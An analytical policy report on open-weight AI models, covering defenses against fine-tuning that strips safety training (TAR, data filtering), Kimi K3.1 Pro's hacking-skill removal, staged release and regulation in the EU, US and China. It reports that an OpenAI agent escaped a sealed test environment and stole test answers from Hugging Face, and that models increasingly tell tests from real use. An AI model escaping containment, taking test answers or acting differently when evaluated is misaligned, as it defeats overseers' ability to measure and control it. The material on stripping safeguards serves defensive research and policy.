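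A fix only helps if somebody installs it. Many of the attacks in autumn 2026 exploited old mistakes that nobody had corrected, and four to seven months is a short time for a hospital or small firm to catch up after neglecting its computers for years.

An ordinary criminal needs only one careless victim, but someone who wants to destroy humanity must also defeat the best-defended governments and companies, which are the most likely to have the strongest models. This advantage for defenders makes extinction by hacking alone very unlikely.

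A lead of a few months in AI helps defenders much less in biology than in software. A pandemic can start wherever defenses are weakest and spread by itself to everyone else. Better models may help scientists design a vaccine within days, but factories still have to make billions of doses and health workers still have to give them.

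## Can open weights be built so that a stripped copy stays harmless?

A lead over open-weight models gives people more time to prepare, but once a developer has published weights, it can't improve the copies people already have. Before release, it can try to build the model so that stripping its safety training gains an attacker very little. It can train the model to keep refusing even after fine-tuning, or keep it from learning dangerous knowledge in the first place. Attempts to make refusals permanent have mostly failed. Leaving out dangerous knowledge has worked in small experiments on biology, but the one large company known to have tried something similar with hacking only slightly reduced its model's ability.

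### Training against simulated tampering

A few updates to the weights can remove most ordinary refusals. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) presents a method called TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which is meant to make safeguards harder to remove.

TAR rehearses the attack in advance. The developer starts with a model that already has some ordinary safeguard. In each round, the training program fine-tunes the model as an attacker would and measures how dangerous the result is. It then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. Over many rounds, the training tries to minimize this sum:

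a × L_danger(attack(θ)) + b × L_ability(θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, and attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack. L_danger is low when the attacked copy is still safe, L_ability is low when the unattacked model is good at ordinary work, and a and b set the balance between them. It is impractical to calculate exactly how changing θ would affect the result of a whole attack, so TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights and applies to the original model the correction that would make the attacked copy safer.

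The choice of L_danger mattered a great deal. When training rewarded large errors in the attacked copy, the model learned to produce enormous errors for the first few steps of an attack, and then the attacker quickly recovered. Rewarding uncertainty worked better, and the attacked copy spread its predictions over many possible next words throughout the attack.

The team used TAR on Llama 3 8B in two ways. One version was meant to hide the model's knowledge of biology, chemistry and hacking. The table shows accuracy on the WMDP questions, where guessing gives 25%, averaged over up to 26 fine-tuning attacks. Most of these attacks ran for 500 steps (updates to the weights). RMU is an earlier method of hiding knowledge.

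| Subject | No safeguard | TAR, before attacks | TAR, after attacks | RMU, after attacks | General accuracy lost with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 64.9% | 12.6 points |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 46.0% | 11.7 points |
| Hacking | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 42.2% | 7.5 points |

These results are impressive, but general accuracy fell by 10.6 points on average, from about 68% to about 57%. Few companies would accept a drop that large in a product.

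The other version was meant to make refusals survive tampering, but it was much less effective. After tampering, jailbreak prompts got harmful answers 63.9% of the time (the paper also gives 61.7%), compared with 72.5% for the ordinary safety-trained model. Its conversation score fell from 8.1 to 6.3. This version had only 100 rounds of training against attacks, while the knowledge versions had 750, so longer training might have helped.

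Representation noising, a related defense that Rosati and others published the same year, trains a model so that its activations on harmful text look like random noise. This should leave little for an attacker's fine-tuning to recover. The protection failed in tests by Tamirisa and colleagues, where a model trained this way gave harmful answers 74.5% of the time after tampering. The tests used an older Llama model, so the comparison with TAR isn't exact.

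### What other testers found

Tamirisa and colleagues tested their method, TAR, harder than most researchers test their own defenses. They kept adding attacks that broke earlier versions, and they reported that TAR was weaker against some kinds of fine-tuning that its training hadn't included. But outsiders tend to be better at breaking a defense than the people who invented it.

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2024) re-examined TAR and representation noising and found their protection much more fragile than the original results suggested. According to the summary in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025), TAR struggled to resist fine-tuning and also made the model less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. O'Brien's team considered using TAR in its own experiments but decided against it, partly because it was expensive and delicate.

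Qi, Wei and colleagues warn more broadly that tests can easily make such a defense seem more durable than it is. A safeguard that withstands 26 attacks may still fail against one the testers didn't try. Small choices in how the testers set up the fine-tuning can also change the result. The team recommends that researchers limit their claims to specific, carefully tested kinds of attacker.

Defenses had not improved much by March 2026. Casper and colleagues write that papers on new defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but that when outsiders test them, the best hold for only several hundred training steps. The gap is partly due to the different units, since 500 steps would use 8,000 examples if each step used 16. Even so, several hundred steps is a short training run, and the defenses that last longest usually damage the model's knowledge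 and fluency the most.

*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) likewise finds that simple attacks can still defeat defenses against fine-tuning.

Another project, led by the University of Waterloo and the safety organization FAR.AI, built a standard set of tampering tests called TamperBench. The team tested 21 popular open-weight models and could get past the safeguards of all of them, according to the university's announcement, *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*. The announcement doesn't give success rates or describe how useful the harmful answers were. The result is better evidence about the safeguards developers ship than about the best that researchers could build. Saad Hossain, who led the study, said that current defenses don't appear strong enough to guarantee that a public model stays safe when someone chooses to modify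 it.

A plausible reason these defenses keep failing is that fine-tuning leaves the model's underlying abilities in place. Jain and others, quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, describe it as adding a thin "wrapper" around those abilities. Shallow safety training, which mainly changes the first few words of an answer, is an extreme case. TAR makes the wrapper harder to remove, but the model still has the knowledge.

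Stronger safeguards may be possible. Casper and colleagues suggest training models against a much wider range of attacks, continuing that training for longer, or starting it during pre-training. They also accept that methods applied after pre-training may have a fundamental limit, and that an attacker with enough fine-tuning and data can undo any safeguard. The realistic aim is therefore to make tampering more difficult.

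### Leaving the knowledge out

If a model's training data left out certain information, an attacker has to add it through further training, which should be harder than getting the model to output information it already contains. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by removing material related to biological weapons from a body of text and training language models from scratch on the rest.

The filter had two stages. A simple program checked every document for a list of technical terms. More than 90% of the documents contained fewer than two of these terms, and the program kept them without further review. A small language model, trained partly on examples labeled by experts, could then classify the rest by whether they were actually about dangerous biology. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the main model.

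The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every document the word list had flagged, 8% to 9% of the total. This must have removed a lot of harmless biology, but the researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little.

It was difficult to measure how little the filtered models knew, because a model can score 46% on the standard WMDP biology questions by always choosing the longest answer. The researchers therefore used 868 questions that other models couldn't guess from the options alone. They also ran a second test in which the model never saw the options together, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it.

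The researchers then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on scientific papers about the missing subjects. The filtered models resisted substantially throughout attacks of 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as methods applied after pre-training had held up. Fine-tuning the filtered models on ordinary encyclopedia text didn't increase their knowledge of dangerous biology. Fine-tuning on the same text quickly eroded circuit breaking, an alternative method that retrains a finished model to scramble its activations when it processes dangerous material.

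The researchers found no overall decline from filtering in common sense, reading comprehension or general knowledge outside biology. This is much better than the 10.6-point drop from TAR, but the models were small and deliberately undertrained, because the team stopped training once the unfiltered one reached 50% on the WMDP biology questions. They were also not trained as chatbots or agents, so the experiment can't show whether filtering would harm performance on longer tasks.

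Each attack of ten thousand steps took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost roughly $100 or a little more to rent. Casper and colleagues also note that thousands of steps may cost only tens of dollars. Computing costs alone therefore wouldn't deter anyone from attacking a model of this size, though they would rise steeply for the largest models. An attacker would also need suitable scientific text and enough expertise to choose it, and nobody knows how much of an obstacle that is. Ordinary stripping doesn't require the long training, the scientific text or the expertise.

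The researchers also tried teaching the models false biology. They had another AI model rewrite scientific papers to include errors, then mixed the altered papers into the last stage of training. This was no better than filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the false papers still taught the models enough about how biologists write to help them guess answers.

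Filtering doesn't always work, even in biology. OpenAI filtered the training data for gpt-oss, but Casper and colleagues cite the company's own research as evidence that this filtering was ineffective. They suggest that the filter's details matter a lot, and note that companies rarely publish them. Casper and O'Brien led both *Deep Ignorance* and the later review of the field, so the review's fairly hopeful view of filtering isn't independent.

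Filtering training data is also harder for larger models. The largest open-weight models have about 400 times as many parameters as those in *Deep Ignorance*, and bigger models tend to learn more from each document. A filter that lets through one dangerous paper in a hundred might therefore work for a small model but not for a large one. Text on the internet is also in many languages, which makes a word list for the filter much harder to write. The developer may not discover that the filter has failed until the end of pre-training, and would then have to start again.

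### An agent can look things up

A filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues showed this with 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. The filtered models did badly when they had to answer from memory, but well when the relevant summary was included with the question.

Filtering dangerous text out of training data has a serious weakness for agents, because a scaffold with a web browser can automatically give the model the missing information. Circuit breaking helped because it made the models worse at using dangerous text even when they had it. But every defense tested, including filtering and circuit breaking together, failed against fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

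O'Brien and colleagues reply that if an agent can find the information with a search engine, a person can too, so the model adds little. That is a fair answer for single facts but less convincing for a long project, where someone has to know what to search for, recognize wrong answers and fit the pieces together. Human experts search their own subject better than novices, and Casper and colleagues think this is probably true of models too. If so, an agent running on a filtered model would do worse research even with a browser, but nobody seems to have tested this on large models.

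### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In autumn 2026 Moonshot became the first large company to publish measurements of an open-weight model before and after removing hacking material from it. It announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in late October, and the weights were on Hugging Face by early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

Moonshot noticed that its model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as training went on. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the company traced this to security material mixed into the general text used in the middle of training and to a set of security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both before the open release and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

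It then measured the effect on a private test built from recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The agent receives the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and has three attempts to produce an exploit that lets it run any code on the target. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81.0%. Maier and AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) take both figures from the company's announcement. Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) adds scores for two other open-weight models.

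All four percentages correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 21, so the test may well have had 21 tasks. The last column of this table shows how many each model would have solved in that case.

| Model | Score | Tasks solved, if there were 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% | 19 |

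If that guess is right, the model completed two fewer tasks after the removal, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even if the difference is real, it is small. Training beyond Kimi K3 added 57 points, and the removal erased about a sixth of that gain. The released model still scores more than twice as high on this test as its predecessor.

Moonshot told reporters that it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", which is a more modest aim than making the model harmless. It says that closed models that have been public for at least three months are still ahead, and by that standard the release may well have succeeded. DeepSeek's model also scored higher, so an attacker who wanted the open-weight model with the best hacking score on this test would not choose Moonshot's. But the standard depends on other companies' models,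 so it permits more dangerous releases as those models become more capable.

The method also differs from the one in *Deep Ignorance*, where O'Brien and colleagues trained from scratch. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which had already finished pre-training. Whatever Kimi K3 had learned about hacking by then is presumably still in the new model.

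Nobody seems to have published a test of whether fine-tuning would restore the missing skill. AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July, but neither seems to have released a similar assessment of K3.1 Pro. Restoring the skill might be harder than removing refusals, because Moonshot took out some reinforcement learning practice, which requires working test environments and, for a model this large, a great deal of computing. But the model is still good at programming, and there is plenty of public writing about software flaws. Most attackers would have little reason to try, since the released model already solves four in five of the tasks.

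### Why hacking and planning are hard to filter

Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best when developers remove a whole scientific or engineering field. It does not produce lasting safeguards when they remove a very specialized topic within a field, or text that encourages a general tendency such as rudeness. Specialized topics probably come back because a model that knows the surrounding field needs only a few documents to fill in the gap. The best candidates for filtering are therefore bodies of knowledge that make up a small part of what a model learns and that developers can remove together with related material.

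Dangerous biology is fairly well suited to being filtered out of training data. It has its own vocabulary, so a word list can find most of it. Much of it consists of experimental findings that a model can't work out by reasoning alone, and most customers don't need them. O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly a tenth of their documents without any measurable effect on other subjects.

Hacking has almost none of these advantages. To write an exploit, a model has to read code closely, work out what the program will do with unexpected input, and keep trying until something works. It learns all of this from ordinary programming. Defenders and attackers also both have to find a flaw before they can repair or exploit it, so removing the skill would make the model less useful to defenders. Casper and colleagues list this as an open problem.

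The missing facts also matter less in hacking. Moonshot's test supplies the source code and a hint, which is much of what a model would otherwise need to know, and a real attacker can often download the source code of common software. A model that has never seen a kind of attack can learn by experimenting on a copy of the program. This fits Moonshot's result, in which removing the security material left general programming ability intact, and that ability was apparently enough for most of the tasks.

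Planning is harder still to filter because no distinct vocabulary marks it. Recipes, court judgments, detective novels and software manuals all describe people choosing steps to reach a goal and changing course when one fails. A developer that removed all such text would have very little left. The model would also lose an ability that customers pay for, because an agent that can manage a month-long software project has most of the persistence it would need to carry out a crime over the same period.

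Filtering training data could keep knowledge of virology out of a stripped model, which would be worthwhile because a pandemic is among the few ways that one attack could kill on an enormous scale. But filtering would not stop stripped models from getting better at carrying out plans each year. That is a problem because the ability to act well over a long period is one of the main things that hostile agents now lack.

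## What can be done before and after the weights are public?

A developer that can't filter out a model's ability to hack or plan can still choose whether and when to publish the model's weights, and what to test first. After publication, websites and computing companies can make a stripped copy harder to get or run, and possible victims can prepare for attacks. The law in the EU, the US and China leaves most of these choices to the companies.

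### Testing the copy an attacker would use

Tests of a safety-trained model can measure its refusals instead of its abilities. The nonprofit SaferAI had this problem when it compared Z.AI's GLM-5.2 with closed models on hacking and biology. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. Those refusals are reassuring in a closed model because Anthropic can keep the safeguards in place, but the same refusals would mean very little in an open-weight model.

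Bengio and colleagues conclude that developers of open-weight models should run the same risk tests as developers of closed ones and then test further, because other people can fine-tune the model. The obvious first step is to strip the safety training from a copy and give it the tools an attacker would use. For the most dangerous subjects, the developer can also train the copy to do harm, as OpenAI did before releasing gpt-oss. Stripping the safety training costs so little that a developer already testing for dangerous abilities has no good financial reason to skip it.

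Few developers are known to do this. Z.AI published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. Government testers examined Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot released the weights, and it rarely refused, so they hardly needed a stripped copy. To test a model that does refuse, outside testers would need either the weights before release or a copy that the developer had stripped for them.

Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so even a good test could miss dangerous abilities. Attackers will also have years to find better scaffolds for the same weights and can spend more on each run. A developer that can't recall its model should therefore want a wide margin between what the stripped copy can do and what would be dangerous.

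### What one more release adds

Developers often defend releasing a model by arguing that its marginal risk is low, meaning that it adds little to the risk from models and other technology people already have. This argument has some merit, because blocking a model achieves little if criminals can download an equally good one elsewhere.

The trouble is that small additions compound, as Bengio and colleagues warn. Suppose a rule allows each new model to be up to 5% more dangerous than the most dangerous one already public. After n releases at the limit, the danger has grown by a factor of:

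1.05^n

It doubles after about 14 releases and is more than 11 times as high after 50, although every release passed the test.

Regulators could instead compare every model with a fixed starting point. If they allowed a total increase in risk of 50%, the ninth release in this example would fail. Its developer could correctly object that the model was only 5% more dangerous than the eighth, and that blocking it would do little good. Marginal risk is useful evidence about a release, but it is a poor test for approving one, because a rule that always accepted this objection would set no limit on total risk.

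The result also depends on which models are compared. The fair comparison is between a stripped copy of the new model and stripped copies of its open-weight rivals. Moonshot justified releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro partly by pointing out that closed models were still better at hacking, but an attacker can't download a closed model's weights and strip its safety training.

### Releasing in stages

A developer can give progressively larger groups access to a model before publishing the weights, which is the only stage it can't reverse. It might start with auditors, then offer the model through its own service.

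Z.AI's two-week delay with GLM-5.3 shows the limits of waiting, since a startup was offering a stripped version three days after the weights came out. Holding back the weights for three months could give defenders seven to ten months, counting the four-to-seven-month lag that AISI measured in hacking. That works only if no rival publishes an equally capable model in the meantime, which no single developer can ensure.

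### Hosts and cloud companies

Once the weights are public, several kinds of company can still get in an attacker's way.

| Who | What they can do | How an attacker avoids it |
|---|---|---|
| Websites that share models | Ban and delete stripped models | Gets a copy from another site or a private disk |
| Companies that run models for customers | Filter requests and answers, check identities, close accounts | Moves to a laxer company or rents chips |
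| Cloud companies that rent out chips | Check who is paying, investigate complaints, switch off machines | Uses a false identity, stolen machines or private hardware |
| Nobody, if the model runs on private hardware | Nothing | Has no need to |

Model-sharing sites have rarely restricted access to models. Hugging Face blocked downloads of GPT-4chan but still lists thousands of abliterated models. Deleting them all would inconvenience researchers and writers as well as criminals.

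Companies that run models for customers can add filters that the developer did not supply. Mistral recently released Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that screens text and images against rules written in plain language. But some hosts sell stripped models because other companies' models refuse requests.

Cloud companies normally see less of what their customers do, but they matter more as models grow. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) notes that running the most capable open models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware. Someone who wants to run Kimi K3 with its safety training removed will probably have to rent chips. Checks on cloud customers could therefore keep many lone attackers away from the strongest models, at least until smaller models become as capable.

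The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* argues that policymakers pay too much attention to denying rivals chips and too little to cloud services, identity checks and monitoring. But checks at cloud companies achieve little if an attacker can easily buy the chips, so they depend partly on chip controls.

### Repairing defenses in the meantime

Some defenses work whatever model the attacker uses. Bengio and colleagues list two-step logins, offline backups, and networks divided into sections so an intruder can't reach everything. In biology, companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences and check who their customers are. This screening is especially useful against stripped models because the company sees the order whether or not an AI helped write it.

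AI can also help with repairs. Google's Big Sleep agent, which looks for unknown software flaws, reportedly stopped criminals from exploiting one in 2025. DARPA, the US defense research agency, is funding tools to translate old programs into a language that prevents a common class of security hole. Cisco has released open-weight models that search code for vulnerabilities.

Nobody has much evidence on how well most of these defenses work against AI-assisted attacks. Funding for them is also small compared with what companies spend on AI. The UK's AISI announced grants totaling up to £4 million for protecting society from AI risks, while private investment in generative AI came to $33.9 billion in 2024. This could change, since the OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to a group of causes that includes resilience. Bengio and colleagues plausibly attribute the shortfall to the benefits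 being spread across everyone, which leaves no single company with much incentive to pay.

### The law in December 2026

#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act exempts providers of open-source general-purpose models from some duties, such as keeping technical documentation for the authorities. To qualify, a provider must publish the weights and let anyone use, change and distribute the model. A license limited to research or non-commercial use isn't enough, according to BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*.

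An open model loses these exemptions if it poses "systemic risk". The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a model can meet that definition by matching or exceeding the most advanced models. The law presumes that any model whose training took more than 10^25 calculations does so. Article 55 of the Act then requires the provider to test the model, including against deliberate attacks, and to assess and reduce the risks it poses. A developer probably can't assess the risks of an open-weight model properly without testing a copy with its safety training removed.

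The rules are much weaker for someone who strips a model's safety training. Anyone who modifies a model becomes a provider, with duties of their own, only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Under its guidelines, the Commission generally presumes this when the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the original's training computing is unknown and the original poses systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 calculations, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

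Stripping safety training takes far less compute than this threshold. Pre-training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours, so a modifier would have to use about 700,000 to reach it. Volkov stripped a 70-billion-parameter Llama model in 45 minutes on one chip, which is about a millionth of that amount.

In The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a Commission spokesperson defended the threshold, saying that a business making a small change shouldn't carry every obligation in the Act. That is reasonable for a company adapting a model to its paperwork, but the amount of computing used is a bad measure of how much a change matters. The law blog Technology's Legal Edge describes clients whose fine-tuning quickly and materially changed a model's capabilities with fairly little data.

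The Commission might still argue that removing all of a model's refusals significantly changes its systemic risk. Its guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. For now, a hobbyist who publishes a stripped model faces little risk from this part of the law.

#### The United States

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directs agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before release.

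Open-weight models seem to fall outside this arrangement, however capable they are. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported the exemption in August, and *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) says it applies to open-weight models made by US companies. Outsiders can't check the details because the White House finalized the framework in August without publishing it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the choice of models among the things the public didn't know.

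If the reports are right, the government doesn't review the models that nobody can recall after release, only those their developers can still withdraw. It is unclear whether the review covers Chinese open-weight models, which include the strongest, but a voluntary American review has little influence over their developers anyway.

The government has used stronger powers on closed models. On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic in a letter that it needed an export license before any foreigner could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't verify every user's nationality, so it disabled both models worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The same letter about a model with public weights would not have affected existing copies. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights, but only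 if applied at the right chokepoints.

#### China

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies in *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026). The draft would ban the export of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict the export of technology that uses AI to find software vulnerabilities. The ministry's spokesperson warned that the malicious-code tools could endanger China and the rest of the world if non-state groups obtained them.

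The draft is lenient toward open releases. It does not cover technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. New open-source releases would qualify for automatic licenses, which the ministry told Xinhua would be approved more or less on filing. Foreign customers could also keep using Chinese models through apps and APIs without a license.

The comment period ended on 15 November. Until a final version takes effect, companies must register before they transfer or license the listed technologies abroad. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases by 22 October, according to a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, quoted in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro a couple of weeks later, so the new system has not stopped open releases.

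How much the ban matters depends on whether officials apply it only to purpose-built attack tools or also to general models that can write malware. The second reading would cover most good programming models, and China has strong reasons to avoid it. Webster notes that open releases spread Chinese technology around the world, help startups attract money and staff, and undercut expensive American services. He doubts that fear of dissidents will change Beijing's mind, since the state already monitors its internet closely, but thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests might. There are signs of such worry. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that officials talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI over the summer about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models.

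### The case against restricting open weights

Restricting open-weight models would have drawbacks, especially in poorer countries, where few people could afford to train their own. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) argues that a British ban on Chinese open models would most hurt firms that can't pay American prices. It cites an estimate that about 80% of startups using open models depend on Chinese ones.

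The same article points out that the agent that broke into Hugging Face in July ran on closed models. OpenAI was testing them internally when they escaped a sealed environment and stole the test answers from Hugging Face's servers. Chatham House concludes that rules should depend on what a model can do, not on who made it. This is a good argument against banning models by nationality, but it works less well as a defense of open weights because OpenAI could fix or shut down its models after the incident.

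Hugging Face used an open-weight model to defend itself, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can later stop millions. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos calls this overstated and says that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". He points out that a hospital can't change its tactics as fast as a ransomware gang, which can do so in a week. He is probably right about speed, at least for poorly staffed organizations. A developer could instead give vetted defenders a closed model that refuses fewer requests, but then a few companies would decide who counts as a defender, and a small hospital abroad might not get access.

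The concern about concentration of power is harder to answer. In June, Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of one government's letter, and customers around the world lost access. People with their own copy of an open-weight model don't face that risk, but neither do attackers, and no rule can make published weights irrevocable only for legitimate users.

Many of these drawbacks depend on how broad a restriction is. Just Security argues that export controls on open models would force developers to check the identity of everyone who downloads one, which would end open access while doing little about domestic misuse. It recommends judging each model separately, which seems the most promising approach because most open-weight models can't do catastrophic harm even when stripped of their safety training. Regulators could hold back only the few whose stripped copies cross a danger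 threshold.

A threshold like that would protect most research and small businesses, but it wouldn't settle the argument about power, because the models it restricted would be the most capable ones. It would also need support from both the US and Chinese governments, or developers in one country would publish what the other had restricted. In September 2026, the two governments set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents involving advanced AI, according to AsiaOne, so they at least have somewhere to discuss a threshold.
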